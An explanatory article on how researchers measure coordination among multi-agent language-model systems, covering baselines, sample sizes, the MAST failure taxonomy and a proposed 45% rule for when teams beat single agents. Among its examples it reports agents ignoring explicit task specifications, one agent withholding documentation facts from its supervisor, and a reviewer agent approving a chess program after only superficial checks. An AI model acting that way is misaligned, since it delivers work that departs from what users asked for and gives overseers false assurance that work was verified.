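# Measuring how multi-agent AI systems coordinate, and why the measurements trail deployment

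## What coordination means and what a baseline must record

A multi-agent AI system is a group of software agents, each driven by a language model, that work in the same environment or exchange information. Many AI products now run several agents on one piece of work. One agent may plan, others write code or search documents, and another checks the result. Engineers decide how many agents to run, what instructions to give them and which agents may message which others. Researchers have begun to measure the effects of these decisions, mostly in laboratory experiments on programming, office tasks and games. Their results are hard to interpret without definitions, because researchers use words such as "coordination" and "baseline" in more than one sense.

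### Three agents and one program

Suppose three agents must write a program that reads a shop's orders, works out the price of each and prints an invoice. An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop, rather than one that answers a single question and stops. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as three steps: plan how to make progress, act with the available tools, and observe the outcome. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as saving a file or running a test, and returns the results to the model.

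A system is multi-agent if it has more than one loop. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) classifies a model that uses tools and reviews its own work as a single-agent system, because all of its planning and action pass through one sequence with one memory. Three agents have three memories, so what one learns about the order file reaches the others only through a message or a shared file.

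A developer can organise the three agents with an orchestrator or as a flat team. An orchestrator is an agent that splits the job, assigns the parts and assembles the results. In a flat team, all three agents have equal standing and must decide among themselves who writes what. Either way, the software can keep a trace, which is a log of the messages, tool calls and file operations. A run is one complete attempt at the program. The configuration is everything the experimenter holds fixed across runs: model version, instructions, tools, team size, structure and task.

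### Coordination as the management of dependencies

The most widely useful definition of coordination comes from Malone and Crowston (1994). *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* surveyed computer science, economics and organisation theory and defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Activities that do not depend on each other therefore need no coordination, as when three agents write three unrelated programs. If the agents write one invoice program together, they need a good deal of coordination, and their work involves all the main types of dependency that the paper lists.

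| Dependency | In the invoice program | Ways to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Two agents need the same file | Taking turns, priority order, a decision by the orchestrator |
| Prerequisite | The pricing code needs orders before it can run | Notification, sequencing |
| Usability | The pricing code must be able to use what the order reader produces | An agreed data format |
| Simultaneity | Two agents must not update the same record at once | Scheduling, synchronisation |
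| Task and subtask | The three parts must add up to a working program | Dividing the goal into parts |

With this definition, a researcher can check a trace for the dependencies the task created and for whether anything the agents did managed them. The definition also leaves open whether coordination is worthwhile. Malone and Crowston treat coordination as an activity that itself uses resources, and they note that more of it is not always better.

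Communication, the passing of messages or files, is one way to manage dependencies and should be measured separately. Kim and colleagues make a similar distinction but define coordination more narrowly, as the strategic direction of the agents' activities, such as when an orchestrator divides a task and monitors progress. The older definition is preferable here because it covers groups in which no agent directs the others or communicates with them. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a test of such a group in a cooking game. Two agents share a kitchen for at most 50 steps, and each workstation admits one agent at a time. The experimenters removed the action that let one agent hand work to the other and send it a message, so the agents shared only the visible state of the kitchen. They still delivered the dish in almost every episode.

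Messages can also fail to coordinate anything. *Beyond Task Success* reports experiments on a version of the same game in which the agents do talk, and finds that high success often coexists with redundant actions and requests that the partner answers late or never. A message count would include all of those requests, whether or not they affected the work.

The cooking experiments also show why task success is a poor measure of coordination. Nearly every method in the silent kitchen succeeded, so success rates could not distinguish them, and the experimenters instead reported how many dishes were delivered in the time allowed. *AgentWorld* (2026) points out that a team can complete its task while one agent does all the work and the others idle. It therefore starts from the actions that achieved the goal and traces backwards, round by round, to the earlier actions that made them possible.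 A language model judges each causal link, so the resulting score is only as good as those judgements. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which part of a team's cooperation works but the team fails because it did not meet one specific requirement of the task.

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded the messages and file operations of teams of coding agents. They found that even when two runs both pass the tests, one may use several times as many messages, file operations and tokens as the other. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and the usual unit of their cost.) In the invoice example, one team might agree on a data format in two messages. Another might write the pricing code twice, overwrite one copy and exchange forty messages before producing the same working program. A developer who sees only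 the test results would rate the teams equal and have no warning of how the second might fare on a larger job.

### Two senses of "baseline"

In studies of multi-agent teams, a baseline is usually a comparator, meaning another system that attempts the same task. The most common comparator is a single agent with the same tools and budget, which lets a developer check whether the team was worth assembling. Another comparator keeps several agents but prevents them from communicating. Kim and colleagues' five architectures include one in which agents work in parallel without exchanging messages and a final step combines their outputs. If a team with messaging beats the single agent but not the group without messaging, the gain probably came from making several attempts rather than from coordination.

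A baseline can also be a record of normal behaviour, called a coordination baseline. It records how often a group under a stated configuration succeeds, how many messages it sends, how many files it touches, how much it spends, and how widely each of these varies from run to run. A developer who has changed one line of the instructions can use it to check whether the group now behaves differently, and an investigator who has found a strange trace can use it to judge how unusual the trace is. Both need the usual range to tell whether, for example, thirty messages in a run is abnormal.

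Malone and Crowston use an example from psychology to explain why such a baseline matters. Researchers compared people's choices with mathematical decision theory, then devised new theories to explain the departures from it. Without the first theory, nobody could have recognised those departures. No comparably established theory exists for groups of language-model agents, so their baseline has to come from repeated observation.

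That observation can mislead if it is brief. Destefanis and Aste collected two sets of ten runs for many of their configurations, using identical prompts and the same named model. For one configuration, the average was 31.4 messages per run in one set and 2.0 in the other. This was the most extreme case on a task that left the agents free to organise themselves. On a second task, where each agent owned consecutive steps of a processing chain, the paired sets mostly agreed. Still, anyone who had collected only one of the two sets in the extreme case would have described normal behaviour in a way the other set contradicts. Destefanis and Aste conclude that a configuration corresponds to a distribution of runs, and that a single run is one sample from it.

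### What a rigorous measurement needs

To support a claim about groups of agents, a measurement needs a fixed configuration, a matched comparator, process measures as well as outcomes, repeated runs, and a prediction tested on new cases. Few studies fully meet all five requirements, each of which is harder to meet than it sounds.

Experimenters cannot fully control even the configuration. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran single coding agents 584 times on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. In their main experiments they fixed the data, prompt, budget and type of machine, and they pinned the agent versions and model names. They could not pin the models themselves, since a company that hosts a model can change the build, load or routing without changing the model's name. Experimenters can only record the configuration as closely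 as possible and note the dates.

A fair comparison requires giving the team and the single agent the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier evaluations varied these, so nobody could tell whether the team's structure had caused the difference in score. They equalised the maximum number of iterations by giving each agent in a team fewer and the lone agent proportionally more. This match is reasonable but inexact, because an iteration in which an agent reads a long exchange of messages takes more computation than one in which it reads a short note.

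Process measures come from the trace. Kim and colleagues calculate coordination overhead as

overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%,

where T counts the turns a system takes. If one agent writes the invoice program in 10 turns and the team needs 30, the overhead is 200%. They also measure message density, meaning messages per turn, and redundancy, meaning how similar the agents' outputs are to one another. The last of these needs interpretation. Similar outputs are a waste when agents are supposed to be writing different parts of a program, but a useful check when several agents answer the same question independently.

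Evaluations need repeated runs because the difference between two runs of the same agent can be as large as a published improvement. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of real software problems. The score from a single pass through the problems varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, while published improvements are often 2 to 3 points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, the setting intended to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a small example: one configuration led another by 0.054 in a single run, but the lead later fell to 0.0035, with a 95% interval that included zero. Both works study coding agents rather than teams, where the order and content of messages can also vary.

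Finally, a pattern found in one set of data should predict something in another. Kim and colleagues tested their statistical model on configurations they had not used to fit it, and it picked the best architecture in 87% of them. In the flight-delay experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the agents' finished programs on flights from a later year, and the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code. Pre-registration, which means publishing hypotheses and tests before collecting data, guards against the related error of choosing a hypothesis after seeing the result.

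### What ten runs can show

Ten runs per configuration is a respectable number in this field, but it leaves a team's true success rate very uncertain. If a team succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, the 95% confidence interval for that rate, calculated with the exact Clopper-Pearson method, runs from about 35% to 93%. At a true rate of about 35%, a team would succeed 7 or more times in only 2.5% of such experiments, and at about 93% it would succeed 7 or fewer times in only 2.5%. The interval therefore includes teams that fail most of the time as well as teams that rarely fail.

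Destefanis and Aste gave teams of four agents a task in which two members held contradictory rules. In two collections of runs with the same configuration, flat teams succeeded in 7 of 10 runs and 5 of 10. Teams in which the prompt named one agent as coordinator succeeded in 8 of 10. Chance could readily produce the gap between that result and the pooled flat result of 12 of 20 (p = 0.42), but comparing it with only the weaker flat collection would make the coordinator seem to help a great deal.

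An experimenter needs about 93 runs of each design for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 70% and 50%, according to the standard approximation. Detecting a difference between 80% and 70% takes about 300 runs of each. Ten runs of each can distinguish a design that always works from one that never does, because the confidence intervals for 10 of 10 and 0 of 10 successes do not overlap. But most design choices produce smaller differences, and rare failures require even larger samples.

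Scoring on a finer scale than pass or fail does not necessarily make a small experiment reliable. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka graded each finished program on a continuous scale, but the weaker combination of agent and model still came out ahead in 28 to 44% of comparisons with three runs each. They estimated that reliable comparisons would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per combination.

### What a group can do, what it tends to do, and where

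*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, what a system can do, from propensities, what it tends to do. Even a large sample could measure either. One success in ten runs is enough to show that a group can write the invoice program. To find out whether its members usually divide the work, check each other's files or leave everything to one agent, an evaluator has to count how often each happens, and the counts hold only for the conditions of those runs. Reliability, which Reid and colleagues define as consistent success across repeated trials, also has to be measured this way.

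Methods for measuring capabilities are better developed than methods for measuring propensities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities, for which statistical models relate a system's ability to the difficulty of a task, while most measures of propensity only average a bias or tendency. Both works propose better measures of propensity, but so far for individual systems. The battery places a model on scales such as risk aversion by using instructions to push it along each scale and scoring its responses. A coordination baseline in effect measures the propensities of a group, and it has had to rely on counts and averages.

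The setting matters as much as the count. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the task, knows the right answer and can rerun the same configuration with one thing changed. But laboratory results cover a narrow range of conditions. Destefanis and Aste used two synthetic programming tasks and one model, and they warn that their specific values will not carry over directly to other settings. Agents in use at a company work on tasks that nobody designed for measurement, and Reid and colleagues expect them to deal increasingly with other organisations' agents, including some the company doesn't know. Observing deployed agents captures those conditions, but usually without a comparator or an agreed grade for the result. To learn whether a laboratory measurement predicts behaviour in use (its predictive validity), researchers need both laboratory and deployment records for the same or closely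 similar configurations.

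## Why multi-agent systems fail: a classification built from traces

Anyone who wants to know how a group of agents normally behaves also needs to know how such groups usually fail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) read traces from seven multi-agent systems and sorted the problems they found into 14 failure modes, a classification they call the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They published the paper in March 2025 and revised it in April and October. The share of failures in each category changed between editions, and some later papers have mixed up the figures.

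### The systems and their tasks

All the traces come from benchmark tasks, which Cemri and colleagues chose to suit each system's intended purpose.

| System | How the agents are organised | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | An assembly line of software-company roles | Writing small programs, such as chess or Sudoku |
| ChatDev | Design, coding and testing phases, with two agents conversing at each step | Writing small programs |
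| HyperAgent | A planner directs agents that search, edit and run code | Fixing bugs in existing software |
| AppWorld | A supervisor consults one specialist agent per app | Errands in simulated apps for music, email and shopping |
| AG2 | Whatever conversation pattern the developer sets up | Mathematics problems |
| Magentic-One | A central agent directs the others | Questions for a general assistant |
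| OpenManus | A hierarchy | Exam-style knowledge questions |

The researchers derived the failure modes from the first five systems and held back Magentic-One and OpenManus to test whether the modes fit systems they had not studied. AppWorld is a benchmark that comes with a single agent, and Cemri and colleagues built the multi-agent version themselves. The April edition reports success rates with GPT-4o and Claude 3, two models from 2024.

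### From reading traces to counting labels

Six annotators used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from the data instead of testing an existing hypothesis. They labeled passages in more than 150 traces, compared each new label with the existing ones, and stopped when further traces yielded no new kinds of failure. Each annotator spent over 20 hours on this, so even if the six had split the traces evenly, each trace would have received roughly 50 minutes. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, so the annotators probably skimmed a good deal of the text.

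Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently, to check that different people would apply the definitions in the same way. The simple percentage of matching answers would exaggerate their agreement. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, and two people who nearly always answer "absent" will nearly always match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

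where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For example, if two annotators each mark a failure as present in 10% of traces, they will agree 82% of the time by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 91% of the time, kappa is only 0.5.

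The annotators reached a kappa of 0.24 on the first five traces, which is weak agreement. They rewrote, merged and split the definitions until they agreed, then scored 0.92 on five new traces and 0.84 on another five. The paper's headline figure of 0.88 equals the average of these last two rounds, so it appears to rest on ten traces, although the paper describes it as agreement on 15. Kappa was 0.79 on the two systems held back. These are good scores for such a complicated judgement, but the annotators had worked out the definitions together, and someone with only the written definitions might do worse.

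Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers gave the definitions and some worked examples to o1, a language model from OpenAI. They then compared its labels with the human labels from the third round. The two agreed 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance would have produced about 74% agreement. Humans had not marked about one in six of the failures that o1 reported, and o1 missed nearly a quarter of the failures that humans had marked. Cemri and colleagues judged this reliable enough to let o1 label the remaining traces.

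The April edition of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* covers just over 200 traces. By October the collection had grown to 1,642, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports, but the conference version still describes a taxonomy developed from 150. The published shares therefore depend mostly on a language model's reading of the traces. This is a reason for caution, because *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that three additional judge models given the same final responses and reference answers could disagree about the detailed cause of a failure.

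### Three groups of failure

MAST sorts its 14 failure modes into three groups. The percentages below are shares of all failure labels, not shares of runs, and one run can have several labels.

| Group | Earlier figures | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 37.2% | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 31.4% | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Task verification | 31.4% | 21.3% | 23.5% |

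A diagram in the April edition still shows the earlier figures. That edition called the largest group "specification issues". The later name is more accurate, since the group also includes agents that repeat steps, lose the conversation history or do not recognise when to stop. One failure mode in this group, disobeying the task specification, accounts for 11.8% of labels in the October edition. For example, a user asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. When the researchers changed the prompt to rule out a fixed list, ChatDev still used one and introduced new errors.

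Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns between agents while they work. In an AppWorld trace, a supervisor asked a phone agent to log in to an account, using an email address as the username. The phone agent had read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number but did not tell the supervisor. The supervisor did not ask, and the login failed repeatedly. This is a clear coordination failure in Malone and Crowston's sense, because one agent's action depended on information that only the other had. Withholding information is rare, however, at only 0.8% of labels. The most common mode in the group, at about 13%, is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, which an agent working alone could also produce. Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for about 9.5%.

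The task verification category covers missing or faulty checks and runs that end too early. For example, ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed every round of review but accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agent had checked superficial things, such as whether the code compiled, but had not tested the program against the rules of chess.

Some individual modes changed more than their groups did. Failing to ask for clarification fell from 11.7% of labels in April to 6.8% in October, while incorrect verification rose from 6.7% to 9.1%. Over the same period, the number of traces grew about eightfold. A different mix of systems, tasks and models could produce these changes even if agents behaved the same way, so the October shares don't necessarily hold for multi-agent systems in general.

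Cemri and colleagues also deliberately left inefficiency out of MAST. In one trace, an orchestrator and a Spotify agent retrieved ten songs one at a time over ten rounds of conversation, although the Spotify agent could have fetched them all in one action. MAST has no label for this because the agents did get the songs.

### Changing the design and keeping the model

To find out whether better design would prevent some of these failures, Cemri and colleagues modified ChatDev while keeping the same model and user prompts. Rewriting the agents' role specifications raised the success rate on the programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a step that checked the program against the task's overall aims, in addition to the existing code checks, raised it by 15.6 points. They also modified AG2. Across the experiments, success rates rose only marginally on tasks the systems already did well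 and remained low on the others.

Cemri and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant, but the ChatDev gains look less certain. The gains are consistent with three and five extra successes in a set of 32 programs. If ChatDev attempted 32 programs once each, even the larger gain, from 8 successes to 13, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29 by Fisher's exact test). An improvement is still plausible, because a reviewer that never tests the rules of chess will miss illegal moves, and telling it to look at the task's aims is an obvious remedy.

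If the gains are real, they show that design matters with the model held constant, but not how many failures a better model would remove. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models will not be enough, by analogy with organisations of capable people that fail because of how they are structured. They may well be right, but testing this would require running the same designs with weaker and stronger models and comparing the gains.

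### Symptoms and causes

A MAST label records what an annotator saw in a trace, and several causes can produce the same symptom. In an example from Cemri and colleagues, information may be missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, or the software dropped it from a long conversation. In an AG2 trace, an agent correctly replied that a problem about ribbon could not be solved without more information, and the other side of the conversation kept sending the same instruction to continue. The label is "unaware of termination conditions", but the fault might lie with the model or with the developer whose stopping rule didn't allow for unsolvable problems. Similarly, a rounding rule that no agent was responsible for, as in one of Destefanis and Aste's experiments, could be classified as poor specification, a failure to ask or an incomplete check.

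Failure labels also appear in runs that succeed, as the October edition reports. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives detailed figures from an application of MAST to agents running on three newer models. Incorrect verification was the mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones:

| Model | Failed runs with the label | Successful runs with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 66% | 14% |
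| Kimi-K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The gap is large for every model, which is some evidence that the label identifies something important. But part of the gap follows from the definition, because an agent that approves a wrong final answer has verified it incorrectly. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also carried the label, so its presence in a failed run does not establish why the run failed. The same work reports overall shares for the failure modes in its own trajectories, but these match the figures in MAST's October edition, so they cannot count as an independent replication.

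The differences between the three models suggest that a failure profile measured on GPT-4o may not fit its successors. *MAESTRO* similarly found that failure patterns depended on the model and on how the system's structure passed partial results along. The MAST traces also include no single-agent runs for comparison, so they can't show which failures came from using several agents.

### Two claims that the paper does not support

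Some later papers wrongly describe MAST as a study of systems in production. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) states that multi-agent systems "fail in production at rates between 41% and 87%", citing Cemri and colleagues. Those are the lowest and highest failure rates in a chart of six systems on benchmark tasks. The tasks differed from system to system, and the chart's caption warns against comparing the rates directly. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) attributes 36.94% of failures in "1,600+ production agent traces" to breakdowns between agents. It combines the April percentage with the October number of traces, and neither set of traces came from production.

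Records of failures in production exist, but they cover different kinds of failure from MAST. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents from deployed agents, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries. Several of these are cost problems, which MAST excludes.

The other claim is that most failures are coordination failures. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call inter-agent breakdowns the largest category, but system design issues are larger in every set of figures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report that 79% of failures stem from "specification and coordination issues", which is the sum of the two largest groups in the April edition (the October figures give 76.5%). Elsewhere they list specification ambiguity, inter-agent misalignment and verification gaps as coordination defects. That definition covers all three of MAST's groups, so every failure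 MAST classifies would be a coordination failure by definition.

A broad definition of coordination is defensible, because dividing a task into roles and deciding when to stop are both ways of managing dependencies. Cemri and colleagues also argue that many failures arise more from organisational design and coordination than from the limits of individual agents. But Nechepurenko and Shuvalov contrast these failures with failures of the underlying model, and MAST has no category for model failures. When ChatDev fails to follow an instruction because the model misinterpreted it, the annotator still classifies the error under system design. The shares therefore don't measure how many failures a more capable model would have avoided.

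## Predicting when several agents beat one

MAST has no single-agent runs for comparison, so it cannot show whether any of its teams was worth using. Kim and colleagues made that comparison on a large scale and tried to derive a rule for choosing between one agent and several. Their rule is that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, then applied it to customer-service conversations. The rule clearly predicted a gain from using a team in two cases, and was wrong in both.

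### Five architectures

Kim and colleagues compared five architectures, or ways of arranging agents and the channels between them. A single agent works alone for up to 10 steps. In an independent team, three agents attempt the task separately, and software joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three other agents for up to five rounds and reviews their work. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its other agents can send each other a limited number of messages.

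These designs separate the possible benefits of a team. Independent teams benefit only from making several attempts, decentralised teams add discussion, and centralised teams add a supervisor that can catch mistakes.

The researchers ran all five architectures with nine models on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged in general capability from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5. The researchers then added two benchmarks, using only eight models because Anthropic had retired the ninth, which brought the total to 260. The preprint's abstract still gives results for the first 180, but its main results and the journal version use all 260.

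### Overhead, efficiency and errors

Besides overhead, the percentage of extra turns that a team takes, Kim and colleagues calculate efficiency, which divides a system's success rate S by its relative number of turns:

efficiency = S / (T_team / T_single).

| Architecture | Success rate | Turns | Overhead | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.466 | 7.2 | 0% | 0.466 |
| Independent | 0.370 | 11.4 | 58% | 0.234 |
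| Decentralised | 0.477 | 26.1 | 263% | 0.132 |
| Centralised | 0.463 | 27.7 | 285% | 0.120 |
| Hybrid | 0.452 | 44.3 | 515% | 0.074 |

For centralised teams, overhead is (27.7 − 7.2) / 7.2 = 285%, and efficiency is 0.463 / (27.7 / 7.2) = 0.120. On average they succeeded about as often as single agents but took nearly four times as many turns. (The success rates appear to be averages over the first four benchmarks only.)

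A third measure, task-level error amplification, compares how often the two systems fail:

error amplification = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single),

where P is the share of tasks solved. A value below 1 means that the team fails less often. On Finance Agent, a benchmark of questions for a junior financial analyst, centralised teams scored 0.631 and single agents 0.349. Error amplification is therefore 0.369 / 0.651 = 0.57, so the team failed a little over half as often. On PlanCraft, where agents craft objects in the game Minecraft, centralised teams scored 0.282 and single agents 0.568. Error amplification is 0.718 / 0.432 = 1.66.

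The centralised team looks less efficient than the single agent on both benchmarks. Calculated with the average turn counts from the table, its efficiency is 0.164 on Finance Agent, against 0.349 for the single agent, and 0.073 on PlanCraft, against 0.568. A developer who cares mainly about correct answers might still choose the team for Finance Agent, but would have no reason to choose it for PlanCraft.

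The preprint's abstract gives a much larger figure: independent agents "amplify errors 17.2×". This is an estimate, based on the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed on about half of the tasks. Based on their success rates, independent teams failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents.

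The systems may also have had unequal resources. Kim and colleagues describe them as matched at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but they also report a score for success per 1,000 tokens of 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the teams must have used around three times as many tokens by that count. A single agent was also limited to 10 steps, while three agents under an orchestrator could take up to 45 between them. Extra computation may therefore explain part of the teams' gains. The results where teams lost are more convincing than those where they gained, because the teams lost despite the extra computation.

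### Where teams won and lost

The table below orders the benchmarks by how well single agents did. The last two columns show the change in success rate relative to the single agent's.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | System administration and similar command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
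| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as email and scheduling | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |

The largest gain was 80.8%, for centralised teams on Finance Agent. The largest loss was 70.0%, for independent teams on PlanCraft, which had a success rate of only 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%. These changes are relative, so the gain on Finance Agent amounts to 28 percentage points and the loss on PlanCraft to 40.

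Kim and colleagues looked at traces from the two extremes to find out why they differed. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split this into three jobs, of which only the third was necessary. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see. On a Finance Agent question about a merger, a single agent had to go through news and company filings one after another, while a team could give regulatory news, filings and effects on operations to different agents and combine what they found.

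In Malone and Crowston's terms, the steps in PlanCraft are mostly prerequisites for one another, while the parts of the financial question depend on each other only when someone combines them. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on examples chosen after the results were known. Kim and colleagues also score each benchmark for "domain complexity" and suggest that teams stop helping above 0.40. The score is of little use for prediction because one of its three components is how badly teams did on the benchmark, and because it barely distinguishes Finance Agent (0.407) from PlanCraft (0.419).

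Coordination may also account for less of the Finance Agent gain than the headline figure suggests. Agents in the independent teams exchanged no messages, yet these teams still beat the single agent by 57%, so most of the gain was available from combining three separate attempts. Adding an orchestrator raised success from about 55% to 63%.

Elsewhere, review by other agents did seem to catch some mistakes. Kim and colleagues looked for cases where an agent left out information that it or another agent had already established. These omissions affected 15.8 to 25.2% of single-agent results and 8.3% of results from centralised teams. However, 12.4% of hybrid teams' results showed coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. Workers in hybrid teams could also message each other directly, which evidently caused confusion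 as well as giving them more chances to help each other.

Kim and colleagues argue that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little computation once a team exceeds three or four members. The results of their own small trial with up to nine agents are less clear. Teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams on the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

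### Deriving the 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues used a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome. The outcome here is a configuration's success rate. The factors include the model's general capability, the number of tools and agents, the coordination measures and the baseline P, which is the single agent's success rate on the same kind of task. The formula also has interaction terms, which allow the effect of one factor to depend on another. Three of its 20 terms matter for the threshold:

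success = … + 0.250 P + 0.040 A − 0.236 (P × A) + …

A is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. P and A are both in standardised units, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. Collecting the terms that contain A gives the estimated effect of adding agents:

effect of A = 0.040 − 0.236 P.

This is positive when P is low and negative when P is high. It reaches zero at

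P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17,

or about 0.17 standard deviations above the average baseline. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of roughly 45%. The benchmark averages imply a mean baseline of about 46%, so an exact conversion should come out slightly above that, but the difference is too small to matter.

The uncertainty in the coefficients matters more. The 95% interval for the coefficient of 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the interaction is exactly −0.236, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average baseline to 0.66 above it. The derivation also assumes that overhead, efficiency and redundancy stay the same as the number of agents increases, but all three change when a developer replaces one agent with a team.

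### How well the data support it

The argument for a threshold depends entirely on the interaction term, which is less secure than it first appears. Its p-value is 0.004 if the 260 configurations count as independent observations, but they come from only six benchmarks, and baselines vary mostly between benchmarks. Similarly, a survey of 260 pupils from six schools has closer to six observations than 260 for measuring the effect of school size. When Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with a cluster-robust correction, which accounts for this grouping, the interaction's p-value rose to 0.105.

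The baseline's own coefficient remained significant after the correction (p = 0.004), and the paper takes this as confirmation that the benefit of coordination disappears as single agents improve. The result seems to me too weak to confirm that.

The regression predicts how often a system succeeds, not how much a team gains over a single agent. A positive coefficient on the baseline therefore mainly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for several. An interaction between the baseline and the trace-based error measure was also significant (p = 0.030), but the threshold does not depend on it.

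The full formula predicts success only moderately well. Kim and colleagues fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations, predicted the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth in turn. The cross-validated R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, fell from about 0.51 with 180 configurations to 0.373 with 260. A much simpler formula that uses only the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360, so adding the coordination measures, the baseline and all the interactions raises R² by only 0.013.

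This is less surprising given that the regression used a single value per architecture for each coordination measure, such as overhead or efficiency, across all benchmarks. The measures therefore contain no information about how a team behaved on a particular kind of task. None of the five measures has a statistically significant effect of its own.

The formula looks better at choosing architectures than at forecasting scores. Its success rate on held-out configurations is 87%, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a formula based on capability alone. Choosing an architecture is easier than forecasting a score, and may be more useful. But the held-out configurations came from benchmarks also used to fit the formula. For three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus, it chose a hybrid team each time, when a centralised or decentralised team did best.

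The threshold itself did better on those three models. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of the tasks alone, and its best team gained 3 points. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 36% and 34% alone, and their best teams gained 14 points each. Kim and colleagues also checked the threshold on 16 combinations of model and benchmark from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and in 15 it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent.

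That check has two weaknesses. Each combination had only 20 tasks, so a typical score could be off by about 20 points in either direction. The same single-agent score was also used both to place a combination above or below 45% and to calculate the team's apparent gain. An unlucky run could therefore both push an agent's score below 45% and make the team look better, which would count as a success for the rule. Yang and Shi simulated a check of this size and found that it would reach 15 out of 16 in only 4% of cases even if team gains really did decline with capability.

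The single-agent success rate also fails to explain some of the benchmark averages. It was almost the same on Terminal-Bench and Finance Agent, yet centralised teams did 19.2% worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench and 80.8% better on Finance Agent. On WorkBench, decentralised teams did 5.6% better even though single agents already solved 62.9% of the tasks. The single-agent rate may be a reasonable first guess at whether a team will help, but these cases suggest that the structure of the task matters at least as much.

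### A test with simulated customers

In all six benchmarks, the agent gets a task and works alone. Yang and Shi tested whether the threshold holds when an agent has to deal with a customer, who may provide information late or ask for something company policy forbids. They pre-registered the study, kept a public log of later changes, and collected about 7,950 simulated conversations.

The study used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with airline, retail and telecom tasks in which a language model plays the customer. The benchmark scores a conversation mainly by its result, such as whether the right booking is in the database at the end. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools and must change settings on a phone, so the agent cannot solve the problem alone.

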